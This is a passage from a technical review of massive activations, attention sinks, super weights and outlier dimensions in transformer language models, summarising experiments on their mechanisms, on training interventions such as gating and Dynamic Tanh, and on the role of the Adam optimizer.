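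When the block received random vectors with heavy-tailed entries, its output depended on the position of the largest entry. The block produced massive activations when that entry was moved to coordinate 894, but not when it was moved to coordinate 0 or 1742.

Their theorem describes what happens when one input coordinate takes a value $x$ that grows without limit. The output approaches $x^2$ times a fixed vector,

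$$y^\star = \sum_{j:\,G_{ji} > 0} G_{ji}\,P_{ji}\,w_j,$$

where $G_{ji}$ and $P_{ji}$ are hidden unit $j$'s gate and up weights for coordinate $i$, and $w_j$ is the column of the down-projection through which the unit writes. Units with a negative gate weight drop out because SiLU closes them. For coordinate 894, one unit accounts for 99.98% of the sum of squared coefficients, and its column already has the shape of the massive activations. The other models have the same structure, though two or three units usually share the work. A minus sign in the table means that the coordinate must be strongly negative.

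| Model | Layer | Gating coordinate | Sign | Main hidden units | Cosine, gate values before and after SiLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 2 | 894 | + | 1417 | 0.86 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 2 | 310 | + | 10411, 7890 | 0.97 |
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 2 | 717 | + | 2427, 198 | 0.92 |
| Ministral-3-3B | 3 | 2 | − | 0, 2 | 0.79 |
| QwQ-32B | 5 | 4626 | − | 11696, 1368 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 2 | 1395 | − | 5601, 3295, 3750 | 0.23 |

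The last column tests the assumption that SiLU acts like the identity, which would give a cosine close to 1. Mao and colleagues conclude that only LLaMA-2-7B approximately meets it. The formula for $U_k$ therefore doesn't hold in general, because it sums over all hidden units. But the quadratic growth still holds, since it only requires SiLU to be close to the identity for the few units that write the massive activations. The low cosines in the Qwen-based models would be expected if many other units have strongly negative gate values, which SiLU maps to nearly zero.

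"Controlled by a single coordinate" still overstates the role of coordinate 894. Mao and colleagues also overwrote this coordinate in the first token of ten ordinary sentences and measured how much attention that token received in the next layer. Its share was 0.89 with the original value of about 8.8 and stayed at 0.89 when they lowered the value to 0 or even −2.5. It fell to 0.46 only at −7.5 and below. If nothing else contributed to the trigger, setting the coordinate to 0 should have been enough to reduce the token's share. The rest of the first token's vector probably also points partly in the trigger direction, so coordinate 894 has to be negative enough to outweigh it.

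Some models depend heavily on a single weight. In the four-coordinate example, setting the weight of 4 to zero would remove the massive activation at A. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models* (2024), Yu, Wang and colleagues identified individual weights whose removal severely degrades a real model, and named them super weights. Sun and colleagues connect super weights to the large down-projection weights in step-up blocks.

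Large weights are not always super weights. *Super Weights in LLMs and the Failure of Selective Training* (2026) confirms that zeroing super weights damages the open models OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B. But zeroing the largest weights in Qwen2.5-1.5B and Gemma-2-9B-it has no effect, even though Qwen's largest weights reach 1.20 and OLMo-1B's reach only 0.83. This may be because the eigenvalue of the quadratic form depends on the gate row, the up row and the down-projection weight together, so a large weight does little if the other two parts of its unit are small or match no token. Qwen2.5-1.5B also has three hidden units that write similar patterns, so it may have no single point of failure.

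Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) describe the process at the level of a whole layer in *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*. In Qwen3-4B, massive activations appear at layer 7 across several kinds of task, whether the input has 10 tokens or more than 1,000. The normalisation before that layer's feed-forward block gives the first token a much longer vector than the others. This normalisation scales all vectors to the same length and then multiplies each coordinate by a gain, so the first token's vector must be concentrated on coordinates with large gains. Shi and colleagues' measurements confirm this. The feed-forward block then amplifies the vector further.

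The title somewhat overstates that layer's role. When Shi and colleagues removed its feed-forward block, large values still appeared in the middle layers but faded in deeper ones. Without the normalisation, the massive activations persisted but were smaller.

The layer numbers mostly agree with those in the other studies. Layers 4 and 7 in Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-8B correspond to step-up blocks 8 and 14. But Shi and colleagues give layer 6 for Llama 3.1-8B, while Mao and colleagues find layer 2 in DeepSeek-R1-8B, a model of the same size built on Llama. This may be because they use different criteria. Mao and colleagues look for a feed-forward output above 100, while Shi and colleagues look for a sharp jump in vector length.

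Apart from such disagreements, these accounts are consistent with a single mechanism. An early layer contains a few hidden units with large, matching weights. The gain and the attention block push certain tokens towards the direction those units detect, and one coordinate makes up much of that direction. A super weight is one of these units' output weights.

An experiment by Raman and colleagues is harder to explain. They set massive values in the feed-forward blocks to zero and measured perplexity, the exponential of the prediction loss. Zeroing them at the block output raised the perplexity of Llama 3.1-8B on Wikipedia text from 6.9 to about 21,600. Zeroing them one step earlier, at the product of the gate and up projections, raised it only to 7.1. But the output is that product multiplied by the down-projection, so zeroing the hidden units that produce the massive activations should also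 remove them from the output and raise perplexity at least as much. Perhaps the remaining units still produce a value below 100, which no longer counts as massive but is much larger than the rest of the vector.

### From massive activations to attention sinks

RMSNorm rescales the vector before the next attention block reads it, which makes different tokens look alike. Suppose two tokens in the four-coordinate example have the vectors (400, −200, 1, −1) and (300, −150, −1, 2). After normalisation they are about (1.79, −0.89, 0.004, −0.004) and (1.79, −0.89, −0.006, 0.012). The first two entries now match because the massive activations had the same ratio in both vectors. The other two entries, where the tokens differed in more than scale, are now close to zero. In LLaMA2-7B, Sun and colleagues found that the vectors of tokens with massive activations vary before the step-up block and have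 cosine similarities close to 1 after it.

If only the coordinates in a small set $C$ matter, the key that a head computes from the normalised vector is approximately

$$k \approx \sum_{i \in C} \tilde h_i\, W_K^\top e_i,$$

where $W_K^\top e_i$ is row $i$ of the head's key matrix $W_K$. The values $\tilde h_i$ are nearly constant, so the key is too, whatever the token and whatever the text. Sun and colleagues report that these keys usually occupy only one or two dimensions of a head's space, which has 128 dimensions in LLaMA2-7B.

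Because the key is fixed, a head's query weights can make ordinary tokens match it better than they match the other keys. Most of the head's attention then goes to that key. For example, with 1,000 other tokens at a score of 0, a token with a score of 10 receives 96% of the attention. In heads whose queries match ordinary keys better, no sink forms. The evidence for this last step is weaker than for the others, because Sun and colleagues illustrate it with t-SNE, which plots high-dimensional points in two dimensions and can distort the distances between them.

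An attention sink can also appear before the massive activations. In Qwen3-4B, Shi and colleagues see one in layer 7, whose attention block runs before the feed-forward block that writes the massive activations. They suggest that the first token's vector already has a fixed direction by then, and that the feed-forward block only makes it longer.

### Clamping the coordinates

If massive activations cause attention sinks, removing them from a trained model should remove the sinks. *Transient Reserves, Sink Dampers, and the Failure of Eigenvalue Reasoning* (Li, 2026) tested this in GPT-2 small, Pythia-410m and Llama-3-8B. In each model, it set the three coordinates with the largest massive activations to zero or to their median at every point between layers. Each text began with a beginning-of-sequence token, which served as the sink.

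| Model | Attention to first token, before | After | Loss, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | 0.547 | 0.550 | 3.8 | 8.3 |
| Pythia-410m | 0.640 | 0.713 | 3.4 | 9.2 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.675 | 0.049 | 3.2 | 14.1 |

In Llama-3-8B, the sink disappeared from layer 3 onward. This fits massive activations forming in layer 2 better than it fits them forming in layer 6. The attention that had gone to the sink spread over the text instead of moving to another target, and the shares going to the current and previous tokens hardly changed. Clamping three random coordinates had no visible effect on attention and raised the loss by at most 0.18 in any model.

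The clamped Llama model reached a loss of 14.1, worse than the 11.8 it would get by guessing uniformly among its 128,256 tokens. Two results suggest that this damage alone does not explain why the sink disappeared. The losses of GPT-2 and Pythia also rose steeply, but their sinks survived. Mao and colleagues made a narrower change, to one number at one token in LLaMA-3.2-1B, and it cut the first token's share of attention by about half.

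There is good evidence that massive activations cause sinks in Llama models, but sinks do not depend on them in every model. Li attributes the difference to architecture. GPT-2 and Pythia use LayerNorm, while Llama uses RMSNorm and encodes positions by rotating all of each query and key. However, the models also differ in size, training data and type of feed-forward block, and three models are too few to separate these causes. GPT-2 learns a vector for each position, which could mark the first token without any massive activation. Pythia has no such vectors, so its sink must rely on something else, possibly on coordinates beyond the three that Li clamped. Models trained with a different normalisation can also form sinks without massive activations.

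The test used only eight sequences, but the effect in Llama is so large that it is probably not due to chance. The rise in loss is harder to interpret, because clamping a coordinate everywhere removes the massive activations but also erases whatever the coordinate carries at ordinary tokens. When Raman and colleagues zeroed only the massive values in the feed-forward outputs of a larger GPT-2, its perplexity rose only from 14.8 to 14.9.

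## Whether the model needs its extreme activations

Setting four massive activations to zero ruins LLaMA2-7B, yet researchers have trained other models that have much smaller extremes and predict text equally well. These results are compatible because they bear on different claims. The first is that a finished model depends on its massive activations. The second is that training needs some function they serve, such as a bias or a way of rescaling other values. The third and strongest is that training needs the massive activations themselves because nothing else could serve that function. Editing a finished model can test only the first claim. To test the other two, researchers have to train new models in which they remove the function or supply it in another way.

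### Constants that a finished model relies on

In 2024, Sun and colleagues set the massive activations of two models either to zero or to their averages over 100 sequences. They did this at the layer where the activations first appear, then let the rest of the computation run as usual.

| Model | Edit | Perplexity, WikiText | Perplexity, C4 | Perplexity, PG-19 | Mean accuracy, five tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
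| LLaMA2-7B | None | 5.47 | 7.85 | 8.57 | 68.95% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Zero | Infinite | Infinite | Infinite | 36.75% |
| LLaMA2-7B | Average | 5.47 | 7.86 | 8.59 | 68.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | None | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.94% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Zero | 5,729 | 5,526 | 4,759 | 37.50% |
| LLaMA2-13B | Average | 4.88 | 7.22 | 7.16 | 71.92% |

Three of the five tasks offer two answers and the other two usually offer four, so guessing would average about 40%. Both models do no better than that when their massive activations are set to zero. Zeroing the same number of median-sized values has no effect. The models therefore need these values to be large, but they don't need their small variation between texts. Sun and colleagues conclude that massive activations act as biases, meaning values that do not depend on the input.

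Each attention head's output can be split into the part that comes from tokens with massive activations and the part that comes from all other tokens. In LLaMA2-7B, the first part was nearly the same for every later token and hardly changed between prompts. Through the first part, the attention block thus adds almost the same vector to each later token, whatever the text.

Image models gave a similar result. Some versions of the image model DINOv2 have registers, extra tokens that don't correspond to any part of the image. Replacing every register's vector at every layer with its average over 10,000 images left the largest version's accuracy at 87.0%.

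Not every model depends on its extreme activations, since zeroing massive values in the feed-forward outputs of a larger GPT-2 barely raised its perplexity. Where a model does depend on them, the dependence may have developed after the activations appeared. Later layers learn to use the outputs of earlier ones, so a model could come to rely on a constant that first arose for some other reason.

### Supplying the bias during training

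If models build massive activations to obtain a bias in attention, a model that already has one should not build them. Sun and colleagues gave each head a learned key $k'$ and a learned value $v'$ that belong to no token:

$$\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{Q\,[K^\top \; k']}{\sqrt{d}}\right)\begin{bmatrix} V \\ v'^\top \end{bmatrix}.$$

The paper compares three small GPT-2 models, each trained on about 2 billion tokens. One was standard, one had a learned sink token at the start of every text, and one had the extra keys and values. All three had a reported validation perplexity of 3.04, but this is so low that it is probably the loss, which would make the perplexity about 21. Only the model with the extra keys and values had no massive activations. It sent most of its attention to the extra keys, even in the first layer. So a model this small does not need massive activations to train equally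 well.

Three other kinds of bias failed to remove them:

- a constant vector added to each head's output
- an extra key and value fixed at zero, known as softmax-off-by-one
- an extra learned coordinate in the queries and keys

The failure of the constant vector is a problem for the simplest version of the bias account. If the model only needed to add a fixed vector to the attention output, this change should have been enough. To see what the successful version adds, let $p$ be the share of attention that a token gives to the extra key. The head's output is then

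$$(1-p)\,(\text{ordinary attention output}) + p\,v'.$$

Since $p$ depends on the token's query, the head can reduce its ordinary output for one token and leave it unchanged for another, so this mechanism acts as a gate as well as a bias.

Softmax-off-by-one can also reduce a head's output, but less flexibly. Its extra score is always 0, so $p$ is large only when all the other scores are well below 0. *Massive Activations Are Architecturally Robust* (Vemula, 2026) reports that *From Attention to Activation* (Kaul et al., 2024) found that this change removes the attention sink but leaves the massive activations. That would be surprising if massive activations existed only to create sinks.

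### Rescaling the other values

Qiu and colleagues argue that extreme values matter because, through normalisation, they rescale all the other values, an effect they call outlier-driven rescaling. An attention sink usually has a small value vector, so a head that gives it a share $p$ of its attention mostly multiplies the rest of its output by $1-p$. An outlier dimension can have a similar effect in the residual stream, since it makes RMSNorm shrink the other coordinates. A small gain on that dimension then removes most of the outlier itself.

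They derive a bound for a vector $h$ with one outlier at coordinate $d$. Let $r = |h_d| / \lVert h \rVert$, let $g_{\max}$ be the largest gain, and let the gain at the outlier be at most $\epsilon g_{\max}$. The root mean square after normalisation is then at most

$$g_{\max}\sqrt{1 - r^2 + \epsilon^2 r^2}.$$

With $\epsilon = 0.004$, the limit is $0.44\,g_{\max}$ at $r = 0.9$ and $0.14\,g_{\max}$ at $r = 0.99$. A model can therefore control how strongly a token's vector enters the next block by changing one coordinate. RMSNorm would cancel the effect of shortening the whole vector.

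To find out whether training needs this, they trained models with 2 billion parameters on 120 billion tokens. Several had gated attention, which multiplies the attention output by factors between 0 and 1 that depend on the token. Some also had GatedNorm, which does the same to the normalised vector $y$:

$$y' = \sigma\big(W_{\text{up}}\,\mathrm{SiLU}(W_{\text{down}}\,y)\big) \odot y,$$

where the sigmoid $\sigma$ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Another variant, PreAffine, multiplies the stream by a learned vector just before normalisation, so that a large number can sit in the weights instead of the stream.

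| Configuration | Largest activation | Final loss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 6,000 | 1.964 |
| Baseline, values capped at 1,000 | 1,000 | 1.970 |
| Baseline, values capped at 100 | – | Diverged |
| Gated attention | 2,800 | 1.957 |
| Gated attention, values capped at 10 | 10 | 1.960 |
| Gated attention and PreAffine | 640 | 1.954 |
| Gated attention and GatedNorm | 430 | 1.951 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 73 | 2.216 |
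| Dynamic Tanh and gated attention | 32 | 2.041 |
| Dynamic Tanh, gated in both places | 53 | 1.969 |

The capped runs are the most direct test of whether training needs large values. In the baseline design, capping the residual stream at 100 made training fail. With gated attention, a cap of 10 raised the loss by only 0.003. So the baseline design did need values above 100 under this training recipe, but adding a gate removed nearly all of that need.

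A comparison of two kinds of GatedNorm also supports the rescaling account. A single factor for the whole vector reduced outlier dimensions about as much as a separate factor for each coordinate. If one number per token can replace an outlier, the outlier was probably adjusting scale. However, the single factor left the loss close to the baseline's, so the lower loss with separate factors probably comes from their extra flexibility rather than from fewer outliers.

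Qiu and colleagues also replaced SiLU with a sigmoid in the feed-forward block so that the block could not produce such large values. This cut the peak to 1,300 and raised the loss by 0.011. In a model with gated attention and GatedNorm, the same replacement lowered the loss slightly, from 1.951 to 1.948. We would expect this if the sigmoid had raised the loss only because it restricted the outliers.

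Many of these differences are only a few thousandths, and the comparison lists one run per configuration. Results from larger models are somewhat reassuring. In a model with about 24 billion parameters trained on 500 billion tokens, adding GatedNorm to gated attention raised the average score on 11 benchmarks from 52.7 to 54.8. But the gated models still have peaks in the hundreds, so GatedNorm shrinks extreme values but doesn't eliminate them. Qiu and colleagues also don't explain why training would need rescaling.

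### A by-product of pre-norm design

*The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (whose lead author is a different Sun from the 2024 paper's) treats massive activations as a by-product of architecture. Pre-norm lets extreme values persist in the residual stream, and normalisation turns them into the fixed keys that many heads use for their sinks. If models use these values only because the architecture makes them convenient, models with other designs should work without them. The paper trains Llama-style models with 7 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens, changing one part of the setup at a time. The sink ratio in the table is the share of heads that have an attention sink.

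| Change | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (pre-norm) | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Second RMSNorm on each block's output ("sandwich") | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, with input normalisation only for queries and keys | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| Dynamic Tanh instead of RMSNorm | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |
| Gate on each head, computed from the token's current vector | 10.1 | 6.4% | 186 |
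| Gate on each head, same for every token | 10.1 | 41.3% | 1,884 |
| Loss computed only at positions 1,024 to 4,096 | 10.1 | 13.0% | 38,470 |

Sandwich normalisation cuts the largest activation to about a seventh of its size but leaves attention sinks almost unchanged. Excluding early positions from the loss reduces the sinks but increases the largest activation tenfold. Perplexity barely changes in either case. Extreme activations and attention sinks can therefore vary independently, and neither seems necessary for good predictions.

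Larger values don't seem to help either. When the model was trained without weight decay, which pulls weights towards zero, its largest activation rose to 12,275 and its perplexity worsened to 10.4.

The gating results show that sinks still have a use. A gate that depends on the token's current vector nearly eliminated them, but a fixed gate did not. Similarly, adding a fixed vector to each head's output had failed to remove massive activations from GPT-2. A sink's replacement apparently has to depend on the token. The paper describes sinks as a learned form of gating that helps some heads concentrate on nearby words. It therefore agrees with Qiu and colleagues that sinks serve a function, and argues that this function does not require massive activations.

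One weakness is that the paper compares absolute sizes. A second normalisation could shrink the whole residual stream, so a value of 92 might still be very large compared with the others. The ratio to the median would be a better test, because rescaling depends only on how large the outlier is relative to the rest of its vector.

### Conflicting results with Dynamic Tanh

Dynamic Tanh replaces normalisation with a function that it applies to each coordinate separately:

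$$\mathrm{DyT}(x) = \gamma \tanh(\alpha x) + \beta.$$

Dynamic Tanh acts on each coordinate separately, so an outlier in the residual stream cannot rescale the rest of the vector. If training needed this kind of rescaling, models with Dynamic Tanh should do badly. Their loss was 0.25 above the baseline in Qiu and colleagues' runs, but they did slightly better than the baseline in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink*.

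The learning rate, which sets how far each training step moves the weights, may explain much of the difference. Qiu and colleagues trained their baseline at 0.0043, but plain Dynamic Tanh converged only at 0.0005, the lowest rate they tried. They compared these two runs, so the loss gap reflects the lower learning rate as well as the missing normalisation. Sun and colleagues trained at 0.0003, a rate at which Dynamic Tanh may be stable. Training an RMSNorm model at 0.0005 in Qiu and colleagues' setup would show how much of the gap comes from the learning rate.

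Tuning may also have contributed to the result, since LeCun and Zhu, who co-wrote the 2026 paper, were among those who proposed Dynamic Tanh for transformers. The paper's Dynamic Tanh model also still had sinks in 61% of its heads, so it could still rescale attention outputs. The result is evidence that models don't generally need rescaling in the residual stream, but it doesn't show that they can do without it in attention.

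### Limiting gradients during training

Neither a bias nor rescaling explains why the values reach the thousands. In the earlier example of a vector with 4,096 coordinates, all 0.2 except one, increasing the large coordinate from 100 to 2,622 raises its normalised value only from 63.5 to 64.

Chen, Lin and Yao (2026), in *Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks*, look for the reason in the backward pass. To train a model, an algorithm works back from the loss and computes for each activation how a small change in it would affect the loss. This is the gradient. The attention weights that carry values forward also carry gradients back:

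$$\nabla_{v_s} L = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, g_t,$$

where $a_{ts}$ is the attention that token $t$ pays to token $s$, and $g_t$ is the gradient at token $t$'s head output. Suppose 1,000 later tokens each pay half their attention to the first token. If their gradients are all equal, the first token's value vector receives 500 times as much as any one of them. If the gradients are independent and average zero, it receives about 16 times as much.

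Chen and colleagues call this concentration a gradient sink. To measure it in six models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-8B, they divided the gradient at the first token's normalised attention input by the average over the next 31 tokens. The median ratio across layers was typically between 10 and 100. Most of the excess came through the keys and especially the values. None came through the first token's query, because that token can attend only to itself, so changing its query has no effect.

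RMSNorm weakens gradients on their way back into the residual stream. The largest factor by which it can multiply a gradient is

$$\frac{g_{\max}}{\mathrm{RMS}(x)}.$$

In the example, increasing the vector's length from 100 to 2,622 raises its root mean square from about 1.6 to 41, which lowers the limit by a factor of 26. On this account, the first token's vector grows long during training because its length protects earlier layers from the concentrated gradient.

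In models with 0.1 billion and 1 billion parameters, attention amplified the gradient most in the layers where the first token's vector was longest and RMSNorm weakened the gradient most. The gradient in the residual stream therefore stayed about the same size from layer to layer. This correlation is weak evidence that the vector grows long in order to stabilize the gradient, since RMSNorm weakens the gradient at any long vector, whatever the cause of its length.

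Chen and colleagues' intervention is more convincing. They trained models with V-scale, a modification that weakens the gradients flowing back through the values, and ran a control that changed only the backward pass. In both cases the attention sinks remained but the massive activations shrank. A need for bias or rescaling in the forward pass therefore cannot by itself explain the control's result.

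One run from *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* is harder to reconcile with the idea that extreme activations limit concentrated gradients. When the loss covered only late positions, the sink ratio fell from 46% to 13%, which should have made the gradients less concentrated, but the largest activation grew tenfold. The run also changed which tokens produce gradients, so it doesn't isolate the effect of weaker sinks. Measuring the gradient sink in that model would help show whether the gradients did become less concentrated. In the sandwich model, sinks persisted and training went well with a peak activation of only 520. Either the second normalisation also limited the gradients, or the model did not need them limited.

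### An outlier in a protected channel

Vemula tested a different version of the by-product idea. The residual stream holds both intermediate work and the final answer, and blocks constantly rewrite it. Massive activations may give the model a stable place in that stream. If so, a separate place for the answer should make them unnecessary. Vemula's design, Ledger Residuals, keeps two vectors for each token. Blocks can write to and erase from a scratch vector $D$, but they can only add to a protected vector $C$. By the end of training, the model makes its predictions from $C$ alone.

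Vemula trained models with 160 million and 290 million parameters and measured the most prominent coordinate in two ways. The outlier ratio is its average magnitude divided by that of the median coordinate. The start-token ratio is its magnitude at the first token divided by its average over all tokens. The 290M models gave these results:

| Vector used for prediction | Outlier ratio | Start-token ratio |
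|---|---|---|
| Standard residual stream | 28.3 | 1.01 |
| Standard, with normalised queries and keys | 6.8 | 0.13 |
| Protected vector | 7.0 | 3.36 |
| Protected vector, stronger penalty on additions | 6.3 | 4.69 |

The protected vector still had an outlier, which was more concentrated on the first token than the standard model's outlier. Making the penalty on additions to $C$ six times as strong increased the concentration. The protected vector in the 160M model also had an outlier, with a start-token ratio of 3.04. Vemula concludes that models rebuild the outlier wherever they read their answer from, and that it therefore probably serves a function.

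There is a simpler explanation. The update to the protected vector in layer $\ell$ is

$$C_\ell = C_{\ell-1} + c_\ell\, P(D_\ell),$$

where $c_\ell$ is a gate and $P$ is a learned map that starts out as the identity. At the start of training, each addition is therefore a scaled copy of the scratch vector. In the 290M model, both vectors have their outlier at coordinate 22, so the model may have copied it without needing it there. Blocking that coordinate from the copy would distinguish the two explanations.

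The outliers are also much milder than massive activations. The standard model's ratio of 28 is far below 1,000, and its start-token ratio of 1.01 means the coordinate is no larger at the first token than elsewhere. The coordinate is closer to an outlier dimension by the definitions used here. Vemula trained one model per configuration. The 290M models are probably undertrained, since their perplexity is about 56, compared with 41 for the smaller models.

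The model with normalised queries and keys is evidence against Vemula's conclusion, because it had no concentration on the first token and still predicted text about as well as the others. The experiment shows that a protected vector does not remove outliers, but it does not show that the model needs them.

### A default towards frequent words

Models cancel most massive activations near the final layer, but outlier dimensions can remain in that layer. Macocco and colleagues, in *Outlier Dimensions Favor Frequent Tokens in Language Models* (2025), attribute these to a default of predicting frequent words. Puccetti and colleagues (2022) had already linked outlier dimensions to how often tokens occur in the training data, in BERT-era work.

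The last step of a Llama model shows how such a default could work. The model normalises the final vector and multiplies it by a matrix $W$, which gives each vocabulary token $v$ a score:

$$\text{score}_v = \sum_j \tilde h_j W_{jv}.$$

If coordinate $j$ always has the value $c$, it adds $c\,W_{jv}$ to the score of token $v$ in every context. With $c = 20$, a frequent word with a weight of 0.1 gains 2 points and a rare word with a weight of −0.1 loses 2. The difference of 4 multiplies the odds of the frequent word over the rare one by about 55. This is a sensible default when there is little in the context to predict the next word from, but the other coordinates have to outweigh it when the rare word fits the context better.

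A finished model could depend heavily on this default, but training does not have to produce it through an outlier dimension. The Llama formula has no separate bias for each vocabulary token, and adding one would supply the same default directly. If the last-layer outliers then disappeared, the result would resemble the one in GPT-2, where massive activations disappeared after explicit keys and values were added to the model.

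One way to compare this explanation with rescaling is to look at the learned gain of the final normalisation. A coordinate that only rescales the others can have a gain near zero, as Qiu and colleagues found at coordinate 304 in their model, but one that favours frequent words needs a gain large enough for its value to affect the output scores. The same coordinate could do both, with small gains inside the model and a larger one in the final normalisation.

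## Why extreme values fall on fixed coordinates, and when in training they form

A need for fixed attention keys or smaller gradients could explain why a token's vector grows long, but not why one or two coordinates account for nearly all of its length. The vector could spread its length across all 4,096 coordinates of LLaMA2-7B, so that no single value stood out. In *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023) investigated why large values fall on the coordinate axes. They call a set of axes with special significance a privileged basis.

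### Why no coordinate should be special

Suppose we rotate every vector in the residual stream, so that $h$ becomes $Rh$ for some orthogonal matrix $R$. We also change each weight matrix that reads from the stream from $W$ to $WR^\top$, and each one that writes to it from $V$ to $RV$. Since

$$WR^\top(Rh) = Wh,$$

every block computes what it did before, and the predictions stay the same. *An Isometric Stochastic Optimizer* (2023) describes this symmetry for transformers in general.

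Normalisation complicates the argument slightly. RMSNorm divides the vector by its root mean square, which rotation preserves, but then multiplies each coordinate by its own learned gain. In a trained model, we can fold these gains into the next weight matrix before rotating. They could still matter during training, when the model learns each one separately. LayerNorm also subtracts the mean, which removes the part of the vector along (1, 1, …, 1). That direction is equally far from every axis, so removing it does not favour any coordinate.

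### Testing normalisation and rounding

Elhage and colleagues measured alignment with the axes by the kurtosis of the $d$ coordinates of a token's vector,

$$\kappa = \frac{\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (h_j-\mu)^4}{\left(\frac{1}{d}\sum_j (h_j-\mu)^2\right)^2},$$

where $\mu$ is the average coordinate. A normal distribution has a kurtosis of 3, and a vector dominated by one coordinate has a kurtosis close to $d$. If a model stored each concept in a random direction, the coordinates would be roughly normal. In a model with 200 million parameters and 1,280 coordinates, the average was far above 3. Rotating the same vectors at random brought it to almost exactly 3. High kurtosis is therefore a sign of a privileged basis, although a kurtosis of 3 does not prove that there is none.

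To test whether LayerNorm causes extreme values to fall on fixed coordinates, Elhage and colleagues trained a model that instead used RMSNorm with one gain shared by all coordinates. This form of normalization treats every direction alike. The model performed as well as the original, and the values on its coordinates were, if anything, more heavy-tailed.

Elhage and colleagues also tested whether rounding was the cause. Computers lose digits when they add numbers of very different sizes, so a model might benefit from keeping large and small values in separate coordinates. But rotating a finished model barely changed its loss of about 3.02. They then trained two models with fixed random rotations between the blocks and the residual stream. In the first, all blocks shared the same rotation. The kurtosis in the stream was about 3, but the heavy tails reappeared when the vectors were rotated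 back to the axes the blocks use. In the second, every read and write had its own rotation, and only slight tails remained. Both models reached the same loss as the original.

Extreme values therefore follow the axes in which the blocks store their weights, and the effect becomes strong only if the layers share those axes. This suggested that the cause was Adam, the standard optimizer for language models, which scales the update of each weight separately. Elhage and colleagues drew this conclusion only tentatively, because they had reached it by ruling out other causes.

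### How Adam depends on the axes

Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) changes the weights in proportion to the gradient. Adam keeps a running average $m_i$ of each weight's gradient and another, $v_i$, of its square, and takes a step of size

$$\eta\,\frac{m_i}{\sqrt{v_i}+\epsilon},$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate and $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant. On the first step, after a standard correction, the fraction is about +1 or −1 for every weight.

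Suppose a model has two weights and the loss falls fastest in the direction (2, 1). SGD moves by $\eta(2, 1)$ and Adam by $\eta(1, 1)$. If the axes are turned by 45° so that (2, 1) becomes (0.71, 2.12), SGD still makes the same move. Adam moves by $\eta(1, 1)$ in the new axes, which is $\eta(1.41, 0)$ in the old ones, so the direction of its step depends on the choice of axes.

*The Loss Does Not See the Basis, but Adam Does* (Singh, 2026) tested this on pairs of small transformers that initially computed the same function but whose query and key weights differed by a rotation. With SGD, each pair stayed equivalent up to rounding error. With Adam, the models diverged at the first step, and by the end of training the products of their query and key weights differed by 56%. This rotation acts inside attention heads, not on the residual stream, but Adam squares the gradients entry by entry in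 both places.

Adam treats all coordinates alike, even if they are reordered or their signs are flipped. It can therefore favour axes over other directions, but it cannot favour coordinate 1415 over coordinate 1416. Which coordinate becomes extreme must depend on something else, such as the random initial weights.

### Training without Adam

The most direct test is to train the same model with SGD. In a language model with 12 million parameters, trained on synthetic children's stories, excess kurtosis (kurtosis minus 3) rose above 100 with Adam and stayed near 0 with SGD. The SGD run took about 16 times as many steps but reached the same loss, so the difference isn't just due to SGD having learned less.

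*S2D* (2026) cites this result in arguing that outlier magnitudes are "preventable artifacts" of AdamW, the version of Adam with weight decay. The experiment can't show this, because kurtosis measures whether values align with the axes, and a model with a kurtosis near 3 could still have one very large direction. We also can't infer from a model this small, trained on such simple text, whether larger models would behave the same way.

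In *From Attention to Activation*, Kaul, Ma and colleagues (2024) ran a larger test on GPT-2 models with 130 million parameters. They also built OrthoAdam, which rotates each gradient by a fixed random matrix, applies Adam in the rotated coordinates and rotates the resulting update back. In the table, "off-by-one" means softmax-off-by-one, which includes an extra score of zero.

| Optimizer | Softmax | RMSNorm gain | Kurtosis | Largest activation | Perplexity |
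|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Off-by-one | Shared | 140.0 | 432.0 | 26.6 |
| SGD with momentum | Off-by-one | Shared | 5.0 | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| SGD | Off-by-one | Shared | 3.2 | 13.1 | 33.4 |
| OrthoAdam | Off-by-one | Shared | 3.0 | 43.5 | 26.8 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary | Shared | 323.0 | 726.4 | 27.3 |
| OrthoAdam | Off-by-one | Per coordinate | 380.9 | 737.2 | 26.7 |

The SGD models trained eight times as long as the others. With momentum, SGD reached a better perplexity than Adam and still had a kurtosis of only 5, which supports the result from the smaller model. But in the last two rows, outliers returned when each coordinate had its own gain, and also when the model used the ordinary softmax, so Adam's axes are not the only cause.

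Longer runs of the 130-million-parameter model, all with a shared gain, help explain the effect of the softmax. They separate the first token from the rest:

| Optimizer | Softmax | Kurtosis, first token | Kurtosis, other tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | Ordinary | 514.9 | 141.5 |
| Adam | Off-by-one | 175.4 | 144.2 |
| OrthoAdam | Ordinary | 446.4 | 20.2 |
| OrthoAdam | Off-by-one | 10.1 | 7.3 |

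OrthoAdam alone mostly removed the outliers at ordinary tokens, but the first token kept its extreme values. Replacing only the softmax, with softmax-off-by-one, had the opposite effect, cutting the average peak at the first token from 7,018 to 1,134, close to the 968 at other tokens. The outliers that survive this change are therefore mostly outlier dimensions rather than massive activations confined to the first token, which makes their survival less surprising than it first seemed. It remains unexplained how the first token's values stay on an axis when neither the optimizer's basis nor the gain favours one.

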